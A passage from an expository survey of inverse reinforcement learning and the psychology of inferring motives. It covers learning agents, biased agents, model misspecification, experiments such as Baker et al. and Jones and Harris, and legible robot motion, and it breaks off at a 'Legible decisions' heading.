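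Playing A twice is worth 2 × 0.55 = 1.10. If the learner starts with B, its next move depends on the result. After a payout, it expects B to pay with probability 2/3, so it plays B again. After a failure, it expects only 1/3, so it switches to A. Starting with B is therefore worth

0.50 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108.

A rational learner therefore starts with B, the arm it expects to pay less. It gives up 0.05 on the first play but gains about 0.058 on the second by using what it learned. An observer who sees only the first choice, and assumes that the learner already knows both arms, will wrongly conclude that it expects B to pay more than A.

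Watching more learners doesn't help. If thousands of them play, each with a new arm B, they all start with B and about half stay with it, so B gets 75% of the plays. An observer who assumes a fixed Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 10 will infer that B is worth ln(0.75/0.25)/10 ≈ 0.11 more than A.

To interpret the learner's choices, even an observer who knows that it is exploring has to know how many more plays it expects. With one play left, the learner chooses A. With two left, it starts with B if A yields a reward less than 55.6% of the time. With three left, that threshold rises to about 59%.

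An observer who knows how an agent learns can infer its motive from how its behaviour changes after the first play, even when the first play doesn't reveal that motive. Suppose the observer can see the payouts but doesn't know whether the learner wants them. A learner that hates payouts would also start with B, which it expects to pay less often. After a payout, the learner that wants payouts stays with B, while the one that hates them switches to A. After a failure, each does the opposite.

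### Inferring a reward from an improving policy

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method. In its example, Alice learns a Japanese board game from her grandfather while Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches her improve. If Bob assumed that Alice's final games were perfect play, he could at best copy her, but by working out what her improvements have in common, he may understand the aim of the game and beat both Alice and her grandfather.

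The method assumes that the learner improves by a particular rule. The learner calculates the long-run value Q of every action, supposing that it will keep following its present policy π₁. It then adopts a new policy π₂, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Like the entropy-maximising agents described earlier, it puts some value on randomness, and α plays the role of 1/β. An observer who knows both policies, the transition probabilities, γ and α can calculate a reward that explains the change:

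R̄(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγE[D(s′)],

where D(s′) = Σ π₁(a′ | s′) log(π₁(a′ | s′)/π₂(a′ | s′)) measures how much the learner has changed its policy in the next state s′.

The first term is the log-probability reward from the theorems on rational agents. The second corrects for the learner choosing its new policy using values calculated for the old one. Once the learner stops changing, D is zero and only the first term remains. Jacq and colleagues prove that R̄ is the true reward plus potential shaping, so the two have the same optimal policy.

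In the two-room world with α = 1, a learner that at first picks each action half the time uses the door with probability 64% after one improvement. The formula then gives −0.44 for the door, −1.01 for the detour and −0.69 for either action in B. These values are very different from the true rewards of 0, 0 and 1, but an agent that maximises them also uses the door.

Further improvements would not remove the shaping, because the shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount and so leaves every improvement unchanged. Bob can learn to play the game well, but an observer of the two rooms still can't tell whether the learner wants to be in B or enjoys getting there.

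In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues first gave the observer the exact policies before and after one improvement. The learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72, and an agent trained on the inferred reward reached 5.68, the best possible. They then made the task harder. The observer saw only 1,000 state–action pairs from each policy and assumed an α of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. Some of the learners also improved by other rules:

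| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Score of an agent trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed rule | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration, a related method | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning, which updates its estimates from experience | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The shortfall with Q-learning was smaller than the variation between runs.

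Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on four simulated robots, scoring performance on a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last. Agents trained on the inferred reward scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, they scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell so often early in training that the method inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

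The observer's agent beat the learner, but this is less impressive given that the researchers stopped the learner before it had finished learning, then trained the observer's agent for another two million steps from a copy of the learner's last behaviour. The scores do show that the inferred reward usually encouraged the right behaviour, but only in the environment where the learner had trained. Only one test, in the grid world, bears on whether the inferred reward would transfer to a changed environment. The observer recovered the true reward up to a small constant when it had the exact policies and assumed that the reward depended only on the state.

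### Learners that sometimes get worse

People don't improve with every attempt. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) therefore assumes only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction it estimates will raise its expected reward fastest. A step in that direction can still overshoot and lower the expected reward.

They describe the policy by a list of parameters θ, and the reward as a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights ω. Each update is then

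θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜGₜω,

where ηₜ is the size of the step. Each column of Gₜ gives the direction in which the learner would have to change its policy to get more of one feature. For example, a racing driver learning a new circuit may care about speed and about distance from the walls. If the driver's adjustments keep adding speed and using up the space at the walls, speed must have a large weight compared with distance. An observer who knows everything in the equation except ω can find the weights by least squares, the method used to fit a line to data.

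The observer can't detect potential shaping here either, because it doesn't change the direction of the learner's steps. The weights are therefore unique only if no combination of the features is itself a form of potential shaping.

In practice, the observer must first estimate the learner's policies from its behaviour, then alternate between estimating the step sizes and the weights. In a grid world with five kinds of region, this method recovered the weights of four kinds of learner, including some that didn't follow the assumed rule. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on a learner that did follow the gradient, and needed more observations for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues also inferred a good reward for the hopper, but they had an advantage. Their method only had to weigh two features chosen in advance, the distance moved and the effort used, while the older method had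 to learn the whole reward function with a neural network.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network instead of features chosen in advance. They assume that the observer knows the learner's update rule and step size, and that the steps are small. Because the policy then changes slowly, the observer can pool neighbouring episodes as if they came from a single policy. Larger pools give more data for each estimate but mix policies that differ more. The researchers settled on 15 episodes per pool.

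In one simulation, a learner spent 5,000 episodes looking for a goal on a 7 × 7 grid. A new policy trained on the reward the observer inferred scored 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for the learner's own policy. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 episodes. The result depended on correctly guessing the structure of the learner's policy network. When the observer assumed 32 hidden units and the learner had 16, the new policy's average fell to 46.9.

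The update rule in this experiment makes the observer's task easier because each update is proportional to the reward the learner has just received, whereas the standard version uses the total reward that follows an action. The observer can therefore infer a square's reward fairly directly from how far the policy moves after a visit. The estimates were least certain for squares the learner seldom visited.

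### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, compared what observers can infer from learners and from experts. The experts are Boltzmann-rational and never change their policy. The learners start by estimating every action's value as zero, update these estimates after each episode, and choose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to their current estimates. The observer knows the learning rule and uses Bayes' rule to choose among a short list of rewards.

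The simplest example has two actions. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits swap. As ε approaches 0.5, the choice of action has less effect on which fruit the agent gets, so an expert's choices reveal less about which fruit it likes, and at 0.5 they reveal nothing. A learner is more likely to repeat an action after getting the fruit it likes and to switch after getting the other one, even when the result was pure luck. What the observer learns from the learner therefore doesn't depend on ε.

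In the next test, four candidate rewards differed only by potential shaping. An expert behaved identically under all of them, so the observer learned nothing about which was the true reward by watching one. When it watched a learner with β = 5 instead, it became practically certain of the true reward within 500 episodes.

Shaping has no effect on how the learner in Jacq and colleagues' theorem improves, because that learner calculates the value of every action at each improvement, and shaping shifts those values together. Giles and Chan's learner finds out an action's value only by trying it, and until then leaves the estimate at zero, so shaping can change which action it prefers. Suppose this learner is in room B of the two-room world and has tried only one of the two actions there. Under the true reward, it has earned something and will favour that action for a while, whereas under the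 shaped reward it has earned nothing and has no preference. The observer can use this difference only because it knows that the estimates started at zero.

Giles and Chan also used a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two prize squares, each worth between 0 and 4, which gives 25 candidate rewards. When both kinds of agent made many mistakes (β = 2), a learner could reveal more about the reward than an expert. When they made fewer (β = 10), the expert revealed more. In small, randomly generated environments, a single episode from a learner was less informative than one from an expert, but the learner revealed more over 200 episodes. Giles and Chan explain that an expert keeps providing the same strong evidence, while a learner provides weaker evidence about many different aspects of the reward.

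To infer the reward correctly, the observer has to know whether it is watching a learner or an expert. On the grid, an observer that mistook a learner for an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 episodes. An observer that mistook an expert for a learner did about as badly. The earliest episodes misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them.

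Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less damage. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ, which sets how much the learner relies on the rewards it received later in an episode rather than on its existing estimates. When the learner's λ was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%, which is far from certainty but much better than 4%.

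An observer who knows even less about the learning rule can sometimes still infer something about the agent's reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume only that the learner eventually does well, and prove what the observer can infer under two versions of this assumption.

In the first version, the learner's average loss from not taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then guess that the learner's latest action is its favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own total loss. But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything else. For example, a learner that always plays arm A may value A at 1 and B at 0, or may value them equally.

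In the second version, the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula and its estimates converge to the true values. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and converts the frequencies into rewards, as if the policy had never changed. The early trials distort the result, but they matter less as the record grows. If the learner improves at a typical rate, the observer's average error after T steps is roughly proportional to 1/√T. The guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely takes some actions. In environments with several states, the guarantee applies to the long-run values Q, so the observer still has to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

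Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Boltzmann rationality isn't itself a model of exploration. Their guarantee also doesn't help with the two slot machines, where the record ends while the first play still matters.

### Biased agents

A researcher can't assign a volunteer a particular bias or look up what the volunteer really wants. Asking the volunteer doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason as with the losing chess player. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulate people whose reward functions they write themselves.

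Researchers who run these simulations have to write the biases themselves. The simulations can show that a bias may help or hurt an observer, and how. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, such as that rational people are always the easiest to understand. But simulations can't show how common or strong a bias is in real people, who have several biases at once, including some that nobody has yet described.

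The biases are changes to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a rational agent as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

V(s) = maxₐ E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

| Part of the equation | Biases simulated by changing it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Boltzmann-type mistakes |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism, pessimism, misjudging one's control over chance |
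| Reward | Giving losses and gains different weights |
| Adding present and future reward | Caring about the best moment more than the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness, or extra impatience about the near future |

The first experiments used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave the observer 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the person's exact bias and used Bayes' rule to infer the rewards. With enough data, every type of bias except the unequal weighting of losses and gains had at least one setting that led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. With 30 steps of behaviour, fairly strong optimism led to the best inferences, followed by a belief that all the possible outcomes of an action are almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann rationality with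 β = 10.

Chan and colleagues chose the strength of each bias that most helped inference for this comparison. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The result therefore shows that some degree of bias can help, but not that an ordinary person's biases do.

Biases help the observer when they make people with different motives act differently. In a driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. The careful delivery robot's occasional mistakes revealed its motive for the same reason. Chan and colleagues also found helpful biases in a grid world and a driving simulation.

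All this requires the observer to know about the bias. Observers who treated systematically biased people as merely noisy sometimes made worse inferences than if they had ignored the behaviour. With 64 equally likely candidates, an observer who ignores the behaviour gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 64, so an observer who does worse must have become confident in the wrong rewards. Chan and colleagues found some evidence that knowing the type of bias, without its exact strength, is enough to do better than assuming noise. This resembles Giles and Chan's result for observers who had only a rough idea of the learning rule.

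### Small errors in the model

Treating a very short-sighted person as merely noisy is a large error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error can be as harmful. They measure the size of an error by how much the person's real policy differs from the observer's model of it, and consider an observer who picks the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

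Their first result, like the robustness theorems in the previous section, concerns the worst case. It applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour and any model, there is a person whose policy is almost identical to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the parameters of the inferred reward is more than half the largest error possible.

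One can construct such a person by making each exact angle in the record, say 12.37 degrees, the driver's most likely choice under the true reward. If the probability rises only in a tiny range around each angle, the overall policy hardly changes. But the observer sees only the recorded angles, and under its model a quite different reward may explain them best. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because it requires a bias at precisely the actions that happen to be in the record.

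Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action depends smoothly on the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make them prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity described in the earlier theorems. Then

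expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D is the average difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the person's policy and the model in the states the person visits. The constant c measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. With c = 2 and D = 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.01 on average, or an error of about 0.1. Lowering this bound on the error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a D a hundred times smaller.

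Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the smoothness assumption. They therefore also tested simulated people in grid worlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. When the assumption was likely to hold, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They found the same with a bias derived from real people's demonstrations.

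## Experiments on how people infer motives

The observers in these simulations were algorithms, so researchers could specify and change each one's behavioural model. Human observers also rely on behavioural models, but psychologists have to infer these from people's judgements.

One long-standing proposal is that people expect others to pursue their goals by roughly the most efficient means available. Even infants seem to expect this. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months watched simple shapes move towards a goal. When the surroundings changed, the infants expected a shape to take the route that was now most efficient.

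### Guessing a goal from a path

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, have changed her mind about where to go, or have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter.

They built a model of the observer around each of these explanations. In all three, the agent is Boltzmann-rational and receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal. Each model uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path, a method known as inverse planning. A fourth model is a simple heuristic based only on the agent's last move.

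| Model | What the agent can want | How the model explains a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | One place throughout | A mistake |
| Changing goal | One place at a time, with occasional switches | A change of mind |
| Subgoal | A final place, and perhaps a stop on the way | An errand |
| Last move | Whatever it has just moved towards | It ignores the earlier path |

In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving around a grid with a wall and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

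The most informative animations had a gap in the wall. The shortest way to B led through the gap, so an alien that walked around the wall was probably not heading for B. Just past the wall, its latest step was equally consistent with heading for A or B, but participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The last-move model couldn't reproduce this because it doesn't take the alien's earlier route into account. If the alien then turned towards B, participants quickly switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. The changing-goal model matched both judgements.

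In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people predicted which route an alien would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
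|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlations are impressive, and the researchers used a statistical check to avoid favouring the more flexible models. But in the first experiment, the last-move shortcut did almost as well as the changing-goal model, because most of the animations fitted both. The evidence that people take the whole path into account comes mainly from the few animations designed to test this.

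No single model was best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best fits what they have seen. This is plausible, but the researchers also fitted a different noise level in each experiment, with β ranging from 0.5 to 5. Adjusting both the kind of goal and the noise level gives their account considerable freedom to fit people's judgements.

The correlations also measure only how well a model agrees with people, not whether people are right. The task was much easier than most everyday cases because participants could see the whole maze, knew the possible goals and were told that the dots were pursuing them. Behaviour alone can't exclude reversed explanations, such as an alien that hates B and walks there anyway, but the cover story ruled them out.

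### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

The models in these experiments assume that the agent knows its surroundings. Suppose a man walks past a newsstand to a bookshop, finds the door locked, and goes back to the newsstand. Most people would conclude that he wanted a book and thought the shop was open. Under the models' assumption, he knew it was closed, so his walk must have been a mistake, a change of mind or an errand at the shop's front door.

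To reach this conclusion, an observer has to infer together what he wanted and what he believed. Baker and colleagues sketch an extension in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it can see, and psychologists have since built models that infer beliefs and desires jointly.

Joint inference doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose checking the bookshop takes the man 4 minutes, he thinks it is open with probability p, and he values a visit there at g minutes more than a visit to the newsstand. The walk is worthwhile if p × g > 4, so g must be above 5 if he is 80% sure the shop is open, and above 40 if he thinks the chance is only 10%. He may therefore mildly prefer the bookshop and be confident that it is open, or strongly prefer it and think it is probably closed. To tell which, an observer needs other evidence about what he believed, such as whether he had read the opening hours.

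### Effort as evidence of value

What people knowingly give up or endure to get something sets a lower bound on how much they value it, just as the delivery robot's detour did for how much the robot valued the vase.

Suppose a woman walks home past a bakery, and before seeing her route, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants to stop there. If she does, she always takes the bakery route. If she doesn't, she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 per minute and chooses between that route and the direct one. When the bakery route is one minute longer, she would still take it by mistake 27% of the time, so seeing her on it raises the probability that she wants to stop to only 29%. When it is five minutes longer, she would take it by mistake less than 1% of the time, and the probability rises to 94%. If she makes the one-minute detour on three separate days, the probability reaches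 85%.

The third experiment by Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Participants watched one alien make several trips to a visible target from different starting places. In some sets of trips, the alien always passed through the same empty square. Participants then rated whether the alien was more likely to go directly to the target or through that square when it started from a new place.

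When passing through the square required a detour, participants came to expect the alien to go there again. Longer detours and more trips strengthened this expectation. If the square lay on the shortest way around a wall, participants didn't infer that the alien wanted to go there, even though it had passed through every time.

The experiment shows that people treat an avoidable detour as a sign that an agent wants something. It didn't measure how much they thought the alien valued the square. The inference also depends on the agent knowing a shorter way, since a walker with an out-of-date map could take the same detour as someone with an errand.

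### Opinions that someone else assigned

Participants took into account that the wall in the maze left the alien no shorter route. But in a famous experiment about opinions, people seemed to give too little weight to pressure from the situation.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer to an exam question. The essay either defended or criticised Castro. The students were also shown the exam question, which either let the writer choose a side or assigned one.

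The readers then estimated the author's true opinion by predicting how the author would answer ten questions. Scores could range from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly in favour. The average estimates were:

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Author chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| The question specified the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

Readers did allow for the assignment, since the gap between the two essays was about 42 points when the author had a choice and 21 when the author had none. But if the question had fully determined what the author wrote, the essay's direction should have made no difference. Psychologists later named this tendency the correspondence bias, because people infer an attitude that corresponds to the behaviour even when they know the situation constrained it.

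The readers disagreed most about writers who had been told to defend Castro. Some seemed to rely mainly on the essay, while others almost ignored it because the side had been assigned. Jones and Harris worried that some readers hadn't paid attention or hadn't believed the story about the exam, so they ran a second experiment with 97 students, who were told the essay was the opening of a college debate. Before reading it, some students had to write an essay on an assigned side themselves. Across three experiments, readers still inferred writers' attitudes from assigned positions.

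The result has replicated well. *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) cites more than a dozen later studies that found the same core pattern in various social situations. In 1990 Jones called the result a candidate for the most repeatable finding in social psychology. But these replications don't establish that the readers were mistaken. Jones and Harris supplied the essays, so they had no real author's opinion to check the ratings against. They could only compare the ratings with what they thought a rational reader would infer.

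### Whether the readers were wrong

Walker and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair because it assumed that everyone obeys such instructions. In a 1980 study by Sherman, only about 67% of students wrote an essay supporting a controversial school policy when instructed to. If some people refuse, the fact that an author complied is evidence about the author's opinion.

Suppose 20% of students favour Castro, and all of them will write a defence of him if an exam question asks for one. If 70% of the other students would write it too, a reader who sees such an essay should raise the probability that its author favours Castro from 20% to

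0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 26%.

The probability should stay at 20% only if everyone complies, so an assigned essay can be informative. But the increase to 26% is small, and the readers in the experiment changed their estimates much more.

Walker and colleagues use a model in which opinions vary in strength, so that people with strong views are more likely to refuse. If a is the probability that someone writes a given essay, then

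log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d,

where s is the pressure from the situation and d is the person's own inclination. They set s to 2 for an assignment, which means that 88% of neutral people would comply, and to 0 for a free choice. Inclinations follow a bell curve centred on neutral with a standard deviation of 2.5. On the 10–70 scale, a rational reader's estimates under these settings are about 60 and 20 for chosen essays, and 52 and 28 for assigned ones. The gap falls from about 40 points to 25. Real readers reduced it slightly more, from 42 to 21.

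This doesn't prove that the readers were rational, because Walker and colleagues had to assume how strong the pressure was and how much opinions varied. They claim to explain only the general pattern, which they find under a wide range of parameter settings. They calculate that more than 98% of people would have to comply for the effect of an assigned essay to nearly disappear. Compliance could be that high in an exam, where students might lose marks for refusing, and readers would then be wrong to infer much from the essay.

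Other studies count against the idea that people generally neglect situations. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, readers knew an essay author's opinion and estimated how much pressure the researchers had put on the author. They inferred some pressure in the direction of the essay even when the author's opinion already explained the essay. A general tendency to attribute behaviour to character would predict the opposite. The probabilistic model predicts both results, because neither opinion nor situation fully determines what someone writes.

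Readers can also infer the opposite of what an essay argues. In a 1971 study by Jones and others, some readers knew that an author had been assigned to argue for legalising marijuana. When the argument was weak, they thought the author probably opposed legalisation. An author who agreed with the assigned side would presumably have argued better, so these readers were clearly taking the assignment into account.

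### What would separate the two accounts

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the same ratings could also come from readers who wrongly believe that an assignment forces everyone to comply, and then fail to conclude that the essay is uninformative. Walker and colleagues consider this less likely because it requires two errors and their own account requires none, but simplicity alone can't show which account is right.

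A better test measures how much pressure people think there is. In 1995 Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro study and asked readers how likely people with different opinions were to write the essay. On average the readers expected about 85% compliance, and their conclusions about the essay's author were consistent with their estimates. This is evidence against the two-error account. But someone who badly underestimates a pressure can still reason consistently from that mistake, so researchers also need to know how many people actually comply.

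Experimenters could then vary the pressure to write the essay from very weak to irresistible. Rational readers should infer less about the author's opinion as compliance rises, and nothing when everyone complies. Readers would be making an error if they still inferred an opinion from an essay they knew everyone would write.

Walker and Vul (2021), in *Blame the Player and the Game*, ran a similar experiment with a throwing game. One group estimated how many players would succeed at throws of varying difficulty, such as getting a coin into a shot glass or a paddling pool. A separate group saw whether a player had succeeded and judged the player's skill. Their judgements varied with difficulty much as the probabilistic model predicted, and the pattern was roughly symmetric when people judged difficulty from a player's skill. This supports the rational account for skill, although the researchers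 didn't have the true success rates. The experiment is less direct evidence about how people infer opinions, which others may have reasons to hide.

In one study in *Adjusting for the correspondence bias*, Weary, Vaughn and colleagues (2006) found that participants corrected their inferences about a person's character only when they had enough attention to spare. If distracted people know the same facts about the situation but allow for them less, at least some of their inferences are worse than they could be. Both accounts may therefore be partly right. Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, suggests that insufficient adjustment may combine with people's estimates of how common an attitude is.

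### Watching a machine learn

Researchers know an artificial agent's reward function because they wrote it, so they can check whether an observer's explanation is right. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people to explain the behaviour of programs that were still learning.

In their first study, nine people watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid with holes in the ice. They said aloud what they thought was happening. Hilpert and colleagues sorted their remarks into four main themes:

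| Theme | Remarks | What people said about the program |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | It wants to explore, avoid the ice or find a quick way across |
| Knowledge | 36 | It remembers where the holes are |
| Decision making | 50 | It tries out moves or follows a system |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | It connects actions with places, or notices that a move wasn't a mistake |

One observer inferred that the program wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". The program's reward function did not include safety. In this game, falling into a hole ends the attempt, so a program rewarded only for reaching the exit will still learn to avoid holes. The observer mistook a means to the program's goal for part of the goal. If the program had been able to climb out and continue, its only reason to avoid holes would have been the delay.

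This is a clear example of the error, but it doesn't show how often people make it. Hilpert and colleagues don't report how many of the nine participants mentioned safety. They also recognise that the human-like figure on the screen and a question about what was going on in the agent's "brain" may have encouraged participants to describe the agent as if it were a person.

The second study had 34 participants and two tasks. In one, a cleaning robot crossed a room, picked up dirt and avoided vases, which replaced the holes in the ice. In the other, a robot arm learned to push a box of medication across a table. Participants watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and wrote down what they thought its goals were and how it was learning.

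The same four themes appeared again. Early on, many participants thought that a robot was trying to learn about its surroundings or that it lacked knowledge, but these explanations had almost disappeared by the last clips. Participants also rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the arm as learning faster later, which matched the rewards the two robots had earned. Observers who notice that a robot is still learning can avoid mistaking it for an expert, which was the error in Giles and Chan's simulations.

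The study can't show whether people would have worked out the reward, because Hilpert and colleagues explained it to them before showing the clips. When participants wrote that the cleaning robot wanted to avoid breaking furniture, they may have been repeating the instructions. The researchers compared participants' estimates of progress with the robots' real progress, but didn't score participants' explanations of the robots' goals. To measure how accurately people infer rewards, researchers would have to hide the reward and train several robots whose different rewards lead to similar behaviour. Participants would then say which reward each robot had, or predict what it would do after a change to the room.

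The clips also left out most of the learning. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 attempts, but participants saw a 94-second selection based on versions of its policy saved every 500 attempts. Like the people who watched the aliens, they had a clear view of a small world and couldn't interfere with it. Someone who works alongside a robot may see less of its surroundings at once, but can watch it for months and, if its motives are unclear, move a vase and see how the robot responds. The robots and aliens also behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching, whereas people often change their behaviour when they know someone is trying to understand them.

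## Models of agents that choose actions to reveal their motives

An agent that wants to be understood can choose its actions partly for what observers will infer from them. For example, the window route suits the careful delivery robot best, but each trip past the window makes a Boltzmann observer a little more inclined to think that the robot loves views. If the robot takes the plain route instead, it loses one minute, and the observer becomes almost certain that it is careful.

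### One minute for near certainty

As before, the observer starts with even odds between the two motives and assumes β = 1. Compared with the window route, the plain route is 1 minute worse for the careful robot and 7 minutes worse for the view-loving one. The short route is 3 minutes worse for both.

- P(plain | careful) = e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.2595
- P(plain | view-loving) = e⁻⁷ / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.0009
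- P(careful | plain) = 0.2595 / (0.2595 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.997

Careful robots take the plain route on only about a quarter of their trips, so the trip isn't typical of them. It is informative because it is about 300 times likelier from a careful robot than from a view-loving one. In general, an action is strong evidence for a motive when it is much likelier under that motive than under its rivals:

new odds = old odds × π(a | R₁) / π(a | R₂).

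For a Boltzmann-rational agent, this ratio depends on how much more reward one type would lose than the other by taking an action. Choosing the plain route over the window route multiplies the odds that the agent is careful by exp(β × (7 − 1)) = e⁶, or about 400. A sacrifice that is equal for both types adds no evidence, so a trip along the short route is no more informative than a trip past the window.

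The view-loving robot cannot reveal its motive as quickly. Each trip by the window or the short route multiplies the observer's odds that it loves the view by only 1.35, so it needs ten trips to make the observer 95% confident.

To use this method, the robot has to know how the observer interprets its actions. An observer who believes β is 0.1 expects frequent blunders, and after a plain trip thinks there is only a 61% chance that the robot is careful. An observer who believes the robot is perfectly rational can't interpret the trip at all, because neither motive would lead to it.

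All of these observers are literal, which means they assume that the agent is only pursuing its goal, even when it is also trying to show them that goal. A pedagogic observer assumes that the agent is doing both.

### Legible motion

Roboticists call behaviour legible when an observer can infer its goal quickly and correctly. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes this from predictability, which means moving as an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. If two cups stand side by side, a robot hand that moves straight towards one of them is predictable, but the first half of its movement could be aimed at either.

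Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, set out the mathematics. Their observer expects the robot to keep some cost C low, such as distance or effort. When the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer gives each goal G a probability

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)),

where V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. (V is a cost here, so lower is better.) The cost so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal and cancels. What remains is P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)), so a goal becomes more probable the closer the robot has come to it since the start. The legibility of a whole movement ξ lasting T seconds is the average probability of the true goal G* along the way:

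Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t.

The weight f(t) is largest at the start, so early recognition counts most.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the hand and 20 cm apart, one on each side, and every 10 cm of movement costs 1. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, then halfway there the observer gives that cup a 61% probability of being the goal. If the hand instead swings out to a point 15 cm to the right and 20 cm ahead, the probability at that point is 76%. The swing makes the path about 11% longer.

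Dragan and Srinivasa measure a movement's cost by squared speed, and prove that in a case with two goals the legibility score then keeps rising as the robot's hand moves further from the object it isn't reaching for. A program that maximises the score without a limit therefore exaggerates the movement into an ever wider detour. A real observer would start to suspect that the robot was broken or wanted neither object, but the formula doesn't include those possibilities. To prevent this, Dragan and Srinivasa limit the movement's cost, and maximise legibility within that limit.

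The delivery robot's 99.7% has the same weakness, because the observer considered only two motives. A detour can rule out one rival motive while making another, which the observer left out, more likely. For example, a third robot might ignore breakage and like the quiet of the plain corridor as much as the view-loving robot likes the view. It would take the plain route 88% of the time. If the observer starts by thinking all three motives equally likely, then after a plain trip the probability of carefulness is 23%, and love of quiet is the most likely motive. If the observer starts by giving the quiet-loving robot only a 1% chance, the probability of carefulness still rises to 93%.

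### Legible decisions

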